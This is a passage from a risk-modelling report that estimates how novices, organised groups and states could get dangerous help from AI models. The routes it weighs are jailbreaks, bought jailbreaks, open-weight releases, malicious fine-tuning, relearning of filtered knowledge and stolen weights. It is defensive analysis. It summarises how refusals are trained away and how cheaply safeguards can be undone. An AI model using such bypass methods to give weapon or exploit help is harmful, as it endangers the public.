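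A modeller can learn almost nothing from a post advertising a jailbreak, because a fraudster could write it as easily as someone with a working one. Suppose that 20% of people in this market have a working jailbreak, that half of them advertise it, and that 40% of the others advertise one anyway. Seeing an advertisement then raises the chance that the seller is genuine from 20% to only about 24%. A demonstration on questions that the buyer chose would be much more informative.

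Even if the Telegram user's claim was true, it might not have mattered much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published a few weeks later, didn't examine the user's methods, but its tests suggest that buyers could have found jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini cheaply themselves. A claim about the best-protected models would have mattered more.

In June, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. A screenshot of a model answering a question it should have refused can show that its refusal training failed on that question, but not that the classifiers would have let a dangerous answer through.

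In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that his company, 0DIN, which promotes its own tool for scanning models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 before the suspension cut the testing short. The decline is useful evidence that old techniques were losing their effect. The 11 can't go into a risk model unadjusted, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests in Fable 5, and the count includes any jailbreak that unblocks only those requests, even though it adds no harm.

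## Open-weight release and stolen weights

Most of the safeguards in the previous sections, including classifiers, logs and account bans, work only while the model runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic could shut off Claude Fable 5 within hours of a government order, but no developer can shut off a model that other people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that this loss of control is permanent.

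This affects how the access parameter, *a*, changes over time. For a hosted model, *a* rises when someone finds a jailbreak and falls when the developer fixes it. For an open-weight model, it tends only to rise, because a new way of removing safeguards works on every existing copy, and the developer can't fix a copy unless its owner installs the fix.

### The barriers that remain

Refusal training stays in the weights after release, but one skilled user can train it away and publish the result for anyone to download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Some models rarely refuse even without this modification. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after a few repeated attempts. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3,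 from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped British and American government testers develop exploits without any resistance.

Default refusals still turn away people who ask once and give up. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. On this basis, a modeller can reasonably lower *a* slightly for opportunists, but not for anyone prepared to look for an altered copy.

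Hardware is a more stubborn obstacle. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which fill about 1,000 gigabytes at full precision and at least 250 in the most compressed version that Reflection published, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But an attacker can rent the equipment or pay a hosting company. AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated network attack cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. (A hosting company could watch for misuse, but the attacker can choose one that doesn't.)

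For a novice with a few hundred dollars, *a* is therefore close to 100% for many leading open-weight models. Retention is also close to 1, because no jailbreak distorts the answers. A lack of dangerous knowledge in the model itself can still protect the public, because it lowers *p*(with) without changing *a*.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In mid-2025, developers releasing open weights typically reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity by training it further, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data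 and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. On a set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the level OpenAI had estimated for human experts.

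Making the model more capable was harder. With extra biology training and a web browser, it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. The retrained model was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Extra training made almost no difference in cybersecurity, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests. No version completed a simulated network attack without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems.

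This kind of test gives the right *p*(with) for an open release, because someone who holds the weights can add skills as well as remove refusals. A helpful-only model shows only what an attacker gets by removing refusals. The result is still a lower limit, even though an expert team produced it. Wallace and colleagues had little specialised data, used simple tools and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers will also have years to apply methods that nobody had invented in August 2025.

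OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used the study to assess whether attackers could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's safety advisers concluded that attackers could not bring the model up to that threshold. On the second question, OpenAI said that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

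The second answer is less well supported than the first. It is based on gpt-oss as released, without a browser, but the maliciously trained version that an attacker might build was generally the strongest open model in the comparison. That lead is also unreliable, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training. A fair test would compare the most dangerous version of each model that an attacker could build.

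### Beam and its trial with novices

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for all four of the severe risks it assessed, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Reflection also compared Beam with 12 other models on biology tests. Beam came eighth on two tests of general biological knowledge and first on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. On the pathogen test, Beam scored 61%, and all 13 models beat the expert reference of 31%. Four other models scored within a point of Beam, so its first place means little on a test of 100 questions.

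Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and had not studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and the other ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, relying only on the assigned model. An expert then graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
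| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi mean would be about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model offers novices material help with a biological weapon.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The comparison had no group without AI, so it can measure only the difference between two chatbots, not their uplift over the internet alone. It was also too small to rule out a worrying result. If one of ten users makes progress, the true share among similar people could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The median is also the wrong statistic for a risk model, because attacks come from the few people who succeed. The Kimi user who scored 56 is therefore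 the most important observation in the trial, but nobody can tell from a single case whether that person was lucky, unusually able or typical of one novice in ten.

The trial also used a pre-launch version of Beam. If that version refused requests as the released one does, some of the zeros may reflect refusals that an attacker could remove. Repeating the trial with a maliciously fine-tuned Beam would address this, and adding a group with only a search engine would supply the missing baseline.

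### Marginal risk and the objection to it

Both companies relied on the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release does little harm if attackers can already download an equally useful model. In the risk equation, *p*(without) becomes the chance that an attacker succeeds with the best open model already available. If that chance is 5% and the new model also gives 5%, the release adds no risk, even if both models are dangerous.

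The objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose that developers regard a rise of one percentage point as immaterial, and that an attacker's chance of success starts at 2%. Six releases that each add one point will all pass, but together they quadruple the chance to 8%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids the problem.

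A government estimating public exposure still needs the 8% figure, even though a single developer may be right that holding back its own model achieves nothing if a competitor releases an equivalent one next month.

The argument can also fail when two models are equally capable, because they may differ in who can use them. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. If an older model is just as good but costs four times as much to run, the cheaper one adds no uplift per attacker, but it may bring in attackers who could not afford the older one or let the same people make more attempts. Benchmark scores don't measure this difference. Wallace and colleagues say they left out how easy a model is to fine-tune and run.

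A decision about open release should also consider its benefits. AISI lists privacy, low cost, independence from the provider and safety research that requires the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a defence built for one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Estimates of *h* and *p* should include how much open models help defenders, but neither side has measured this.

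### Removing knowledge before release

Refusals are easy to remove because they restrict the use of knowledge the model still has. Some researchers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering it from the pretraining data.

Mild filtering of training data seems to do little to reduce a model's knowledge of biology. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. Reflection says that it filtered out duplicates, sexual content, personal data and operational hacking material, and that future filtering will target individual harms. Given Beam's score on the pathogen test, a modeller has no reason to assume that filtering has made Beam ignorant of biology.

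Stricter filtering works better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, meaning the hardest to undo, and cites earlier work on language models in which reversing it took up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of further training. In the paper's own experiments, on models trained on protein sequences, leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Larger models lost more ability and were harder to restore. That is encouraging, since the most capable models are large, but the result may not carry over to chatbots that explain laboratory methods, which are very different from protein models.

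The figure of 305 million tokens sounds like a serious obstacle until one works out the price. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 7 billion parameters the total is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

A rented processor that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish the training in about nine hours, which would cost roughly $27 at $3 an hour. Failed attempts and larger models would multiply the time and cost, but the need for computing power would not stop the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined. Collecting the right text and knowing how to train on it are harder. Filtering therefore protects against novices much more than against organised groups, unless somebody restores the knowledge and publishes the result.

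In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to raise the cost further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during a model's initial training, as well as filtering out medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. At the prices above, that would raise the cost from $27 to about $530. An attacker would also have to find more text, which may matter more in a field where little has been written. The experiment measured how well a small model predicts medical text, so the result may not carry over to how well a large model helps someone make a weapon.

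*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the basis for such figures. It argues that two models can give identical answers, and contain equally little of the removed information, yet relearn it at very different speeds. A measured recovery cost may therefore reflect the particular form of the weights and the training method used in the test. After re-examining the earlier language-model results, the paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. If this holds up, modellers should treat published recovery costs as upper limits on what a skilled attacker would spend.

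Filtering also can't stop a model from looking things up. OpenAI trained its malicious version of gpt-oss to use a web browser because browsing had substantially improved biology scores in its earlier work. A filtered model that reasons well might use a document its user provides, in which case filtering protects only information that is hard to find.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists data curation, resistance to tampering and realistic tampering tests as still unsolved. It also discusses releasing models in stages. Staging would let a developer see how people use a hosted version before releasing the weights, but the developer couldn't recall the weights if misuse appeared only after that final stage.

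### How far open models lag

Strong safeguards on a closed model restrict a capability only until an open model has it too. Several groups have estimated how long that takes by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. The lag on cyber tasks appears to be longer.

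| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, earlier estimate (Epoch AI) | Leading open models | 3 months on average |
| General index, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Leading open models | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
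| Simulated network attack, July 2026 (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months on cyber tests, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed by 6 to 7 months on a cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

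The lag has a large effect on average access. Suppose that 5% of attackers can get past the safeguards on a new closed model, and that 90% can use an equally capable open one when it arrives. With a lag of four months, average access over the first year is

$$\frac{4}{12} \times 5\% + \frac{8}{12} \times 90\% \approx 62\%$$

With a lag of seven months it is about 40%. Improving the closed model's safeguards so that only 1% get past them lowers the four-month figure to about 60% and the seven-month figure to about 38%. Three more months of lag reduce access far more than a fivefold improvement in safeguards does, at least over a full year. During the lag itself, the better safeguards cut access to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

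For a patient attacker, the lag also sets an upper limit on the delay *E*(*r*), because the attacker can wait for an equally good open model. If one will appear in four months, safeguards can delay the attacker by at most four months, even if finding a jailbreak would take a year.

### Why the average may mislead

An average lag of four months can combine a one-month lag on one task with a seven-month lag on another, and estimating risk requires the lag for the specific capability that an attack needs. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. For biology, the tests in Reflection's report compare open models with one another and with experts, so they don't measure how far open models lag behind closed ones.

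Sudden advances are another difficulty. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will reproduce those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open cyber model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

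The tests may also overstate how far open models would lag when used by an attacker. AISI did not tune the models for its tasks and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that Epoch and CAISI both use simple, standardised set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models with. An attacker who fine-tunes an open model for one purpose could close part of the gap for that purpose alone. A cautious modeller would use a range for the lag, perhaps three to ten months for cyber, and a wider range for biology.

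### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model, without waiting for open models to catch up. But the theft gives the model only to one group, which has good reason not to share it, rather than to everyone at once as an open release does.

RAND matches its five tiers of attacker with five security levels. A developer at the third level can probably stop most attempts by third-tier attackers, such as criminal syndicates, but not a serious operation by a leading cyber power. A developer's claim to have reached that level should therefore lower *a* for criminals and leave it almost unchanged for the most capable states. Such claims are also hard to check, because outsiders need a company's permission to test its internal network, whereas anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot.

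The record of past thefts gives no usable base rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case up to December 2025. Suppose ten developers had each held weights worth stealing for three years, or 30 developer-years in total, with no known theft. If the public learned of every theft, the rule used for unsuccessful bounties would give an upper limit of 3/30, or one theft per developer every ten years. If it learned of only one in five, the limit would be one every two years. A range from zero to one every two years is too wide to be much use. The record also covers a period when the weights were less valuable than they are now and security was different, so even a precise figure might not apply to 2026.

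Unauthorised use of a hosted model is better documented than weight theft, but it doesn't give outsiders the weights. The outsiders who reached the restricted Mythos model in April 2026 got access to a service, which the developer could still monitor and cut off. Such cases show that vetting customers is not enough, because attackers can get in through somebody else's account. A modeller should use them to estimate the chance of that happening and leave them out of any estimate of weight theft.

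Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the responses of a stronger one, falls somewhere in between. The copier never gets the original weights, and the copy is usually weaker. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models on exploits. One plausible mechanism is that safeguards keep dangerous answers out of the material a copier collects, so the copy inherits general ability but less of what the original refuses to provide. If so, classifiers both protect against individual misuse and lengthen the lag on the capabilities they block. In a risk model, large-scale copying mainly shortens the lag on other capabilities.

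Theft helps a novice only if the stolen weights spread beyond the thief. If a state has a 10% chance of stealing a model within a year, and a stolen copy has a 5% chance of then leaking to the public, theft adds at most half a percentage point to a novice's chance of access. It adds as much as ten points to the state's chance, and the practical effect may be larger because a thief with the weights can't be banned and can retrain the model for its own purposes. The thief's advantage shrinks as open models catch up, so a stolen model is most useful in its first few months.

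A leak would probably be worse than a planned release of an equally capable model. A developer that expects to publish weights has a reason to filter out dangerous knowledge and to test what malicious fine-tuning can add. A developer that expects to keep them private may have left the knowledge in and relied on classifiers, which would not come with the stolen weights.

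## A worked access estimate from mixed evidence

Bounties, leaderboards and open-weight releases each give evidence about one way to get dangerous help from a model, but a risk model needs a single figure for each class of attacker. The attacker in this example is a lone novice who has a year and wants sustained help with one project. All three inputs are illustrative.

| Route | Chance that it works within the year | Basis |
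|---|---|---|
| Finding a jailbreak alone | 6% | Upper limit for 100 hours of search, from Anthropic's first bounty |
| Obtaining somebody else's jailbreak | 10% | Assumption |
| Using an equally capable open-weight model, once one exists | 80% | Assumption |

### Combining the routes

If the routes are independent, the novice fails to gain access only when every route fails. Access is therefore

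$$a = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that route *i* works on its own. (These are chances of getting help, unlike *p*(with) and *p*(without), which are chances of a successful attack.) Murray and colleagues use the same rule when an attacker can reach a goal in several ways, such as breaking into a network through a phishing email or a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues apply it to stages of a biological attack and warn that treating such a stage as a single route understates the risk.

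Before an equally capable open model exists, the novice's chance of access is 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%. Once one exists, it is 1 − (0.94 × 0.90 × 0.20), or about 83%.

The estimate is no higher than 80% because some novices may never find an altered copy of the open model or get it running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. For a determined novice with a few hundred dollars, the figure could be close to 100%.

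The 83% describes the public's total exposure. For what a developer's own product adds, the open model belongs in *p*(without) instead.

The rule also leaves out any route the modeller didn't think of, such as borrowing a vetted customer's login. Risk modellers sometimes add a "leak" term to cover such routes, though Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Allowing 5% for unlisted routes would raise the novice's access from 15% to 20% before the open release, and from 83% to 84% after it.

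### What better jailbreak evidence is worth

Suppose that further testing justifies halving the first input to 3%.

| | 6% chance of finding a jailbreak | 3% chance of finding a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| No equally capable open model | 15% | 13% |
| Equally capable open model available | 83% | 83% |

The bound is inversely proportional to the hours of unsuccessful search, so halving it would take roughly another 4,700 such hours. That would lower the estimate by 2.7 percentage points before the open release and by 0.5 points afterwards.

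Murray and colleagues recommend focusing on the inputs that could most change the uncertainty about risk. Before the open release, this means measuring how often working jailbreaks circulate and how long they last, which bounties don't measure. Halving the second input lowers access from 15% to 11%. After the release, the third input matters far more than the other two, since halving it lowers access from 83% to 49%. A trial in which novices try to set up and use the open model would then be more useful than another bounty.

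Better jailbreak evidence is still useful if the open model can't do what the attack requires. The third route then doesn't count, and the novice's access stays at 13–15% however many open models appear.

### An organised group and a state

An organised group can divide the search among its members, pay for accounts and buy a jailbreak, so a limit on what one person can find in 100 hours is of little use for estimating the group's access. Until an equally capable open model is released, the best evidence is the price of a jailbreak and the time experts need to find one. If the group can afford that price, it will probably gain access, and the main uncertainty is how long it can keep its accounts and jailbreak working. Interviews with former Boko Haram members support a high estimate, at least for older chatbots. Once an equally capable open model is available, one technically competent member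 can run it for the whole group, so access is close to 100%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on when open models reach that capability.

A state probably has access from the start. It can employ people as skilled as the government testers who found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, pose as a legitimate customer, or try to steal the weights. The most relevant evidence is therefore expert red-teaming and assessments of the developer's security. Neither thousands more hours of bounty hunting nor an open release would change the estimate much. For a state, uplift is usually a more important unknown than access, because its own experts may already know most of what the model could tell them.

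### When the routes are not independent

The same skill helps with several routes. Somebody who is good at finding jailbreaks is probably also good at getting other people's jailbreaks to work, particularly because developers fix widely shared ones. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives this as a reason to expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to be less effective.

Suppose that one novice in ten has a talent for this, with a 42% chance of finding a jailbreak and a 46% chance of obtaining one. The other nine have chances of 2% and 6%. The averages are still 6% and 10%, but the chance of access is 69% for the talented novices and 8% for the rest. The overall average is 14%, slightly less than the 15% that the rule gives. Treating all novices alike would be a larger error, since the talented tenth account for about half of the access. Murray and colleagues suggest representing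 skill as a shared cause, which here means calculating access separately for each level of skill.

An attacker may also lack the time to try every route. If a novice who looks for a jailbreak has no time left to contact people who already have one, the novice can use only one route. The chance of access is then at most 10%, which is the chance on the better of the two.

An open release can affect the other routes too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If a less capable open model raised the novice's chance of finding a jailbreak for the closed model from 6% to 12%, access to the closed model would rise from 15% to 21%.

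For one attacker, such errors are limited. However the routes depend on each other, the probability of access is at least the chance of success on the best route and at most the sum of the chances on all routes. With the original inputs, the range is 10–16% before the open release and 80–96% after it.

Dependence between attackers has a much larger effect. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 10% chance per year of obtaining somebody else's jailbreak. If each relies on separate private contacts, about 100 succeed in a typical year. If they all rely on somebody publishing one, all 1,000 succeed in an average of one year in ten, and none succeed in the other years. The average is 100 per year either way, so the expected harm may be the same, but a government preparing for a bad year should plan for 1,000.

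### Why one average is not enough

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an equally capable open model appears early in the year. The novice's average access is then about 49%, which is far from the figure in either case. If no open model appears, access is 15% and the developer's safeguards still protect the public. If one appears, access is 83% and better safeguards on the closed model achieve little. Reporting both figures, rather than only the average, lets readers switch to the right one as soon as a release happens, without redoing the estimate.

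Using the average also causes errors when other terms change with access. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year without the open model and 200 with it. The expected number of attempts with access is 15 in the first case and 166 in the second, an average of 91. Multiplying average access (49%) by average attempts (150) gives only 74.

Each scenario also needs a range. Before the open release, a modeller might put the chance of finding a jailbreak anywhere from 0% to 12%, and the chance of obtaining one anywhere from 2% to 30%. Combining the two lowest values gives an access estimate of 2%, and combining the two highest gives 38%. Both extremes are unlikely, because both inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the result. If every value in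 the two ranges is equally likely and the draws are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 8% and 34%.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance of completing an attack on a corporate network in two ways. Multiplying the chances of success in each phase gives 8.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview's results on a simulated network give 60%. A simulation can't settle this disagreement about method. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question, which is better than reporting an average of 34% that neither method supports.

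### How experts supply the missing numbers

No public test measures the 10% chance of obtaining somebody else's jailbreak, so a modeller has to ask experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the core principles of the established Delphi method as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Murray and colleagues use a variant in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again before the modeller combines the results. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

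The discussion matters because experts may be answering different questions. Suppose five experts put the second input at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 19%, and using the mean instead of the median would raise the estimate of the novice's access from 15% to 24%. The discussion might reveal that the fifth expert was counting jailbreaks that work on only half the requests. If the experts still disagree once they share a definition, the modeller's range should reflect that disagreement. Murray and colleagues do this by drawing from one expert's estimates at a time.

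Zhang argues that evaluators should specify the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This stops a modeller from choosing a more or less capable novice after seeing the results.

Knowledge of the field doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines forecasts of a trial that tested whether AI models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together. That may mean they learned something, but people can also converge on a wrong answer.

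Experts can also make separate forecasts for different conditions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. A modeller could similarly ask experts to estimate access twice, first assuming that no equally capable open model exists and then assuming that one does.

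Murray and colleagues report that structured elicitation for one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he could compare the numbers with long experience of real attacks. An expert reviewing the chance that a novice obtains a private jailbreak has much less evidence to compare it with.

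### When an estimate expires

The 6% in the worked estimate comes from a prototype that Anthropic has since replaced, which is one reason to treat it only as an illustration. Murray and colleagues warn that red-team evidence applies to one model and quickly becomes obsolete. A modeller can't correct for this by scaling the old result, because an update can strengthen safeguards in one domain and leave those in others as weak as before, as happened between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

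Safety engineers have long faced the same problem. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) points out that changing a system can invalidate the evidence for its safety, so developers must work out which claims the change affects. For an access estimate, this means recording the model version, the date and the evidence behind each input. Updating the classifiers then makes the first two inputs out of date but doesn't affect the third.

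AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists some events that call for new tests, such as a developer letting customers fine-tune a model or people discovering new ways around safeguards. The table applies the same idea to the worked estimate.

| Event | Input to revise |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model, its classifiers or its account rules | Finding a jailbreak and obtaining one |
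| Somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, or the developer fixes one | Obtaining a jailbreak |
| Testers find a faster way to search for jailbreaks | Finding a jailbreak |
| The developer starts to let customers fine-tune the model | Add a new route |
| An equally capable open model appears, or the weights of the closed one leak | Using an open-weight model |
| Running an open model becomes much cheaper or easier | Using an open-weight model |

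Some changes are not announced, such as when a criminal group finds a jailbreak and keeps it private. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends regularly reassessing even safeguards that were strong enough at release. An estimate should have an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner.

After an update, a modeller may need an estimate before new tests are ready. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the new version resists jailbreaks as well as the old one, and a 30% chance that the update has raised the novice's chance of finding a jailbreak to 40%. The first input becomes 0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 16%, and estimated access before an open release rises from 15% to about 25%. Keeping the old 6% would mean assuming that the update can't have weakened the safeguards.

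### Assuming full access instead

A modeller can avoid this work by setting *a* to 100% for everybody, as SaferAI did in its 2025 results. With the other terms fixed, this can't understate the harm, and the assumption never goes out of date. It is also nearly right for states, and for novices once an equally capable open model exists, when it overstates their access by only a fifth. Another argument for it is that *a* is difficult to estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) found it hard to quantify confidence in a safety argument, and a poorly supported 15% may look more reliable than it is.

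But before the open release, assuming full access overstates the novice's access more than sixfold. Under that assumption, expected harm is the same whether the developer has excellent safeguards or none, so the estimate can't show whether better safeguards are worth paying for or how a hosted release compares with an open one. It also exaggerates the threat from novices relative to that from states, which could lead a government to prepare for the wrong attackers. Estimating access can help even when the final figure is rough, because Barrett and colleagues found that the process of producing such numbers can improve the safety case.

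Assuming that every attacker has access is a good first check. If the expected harm is still acceptable, the developer doesn't need to estimate *a*. Otherwise, the developer can estimate access for each class of attacker and publish the expected harm under both assumptions, so that readers see how much of the safety claim depends on the safeguards.

Assuming full access is conservative only for the model under assessment. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a new model, 8% with an existing rival and 2% with neither. If everybody can already use the rival, full access to the new model adds two percentage points. If only 15% can use the rival, the average chance without the new model is 0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 2% = 2.9%, and full access to the new model adds 7.1 points. A developer that assumes full access to its competitors' models as well as its own may therefore greatly understate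 what its release would add.
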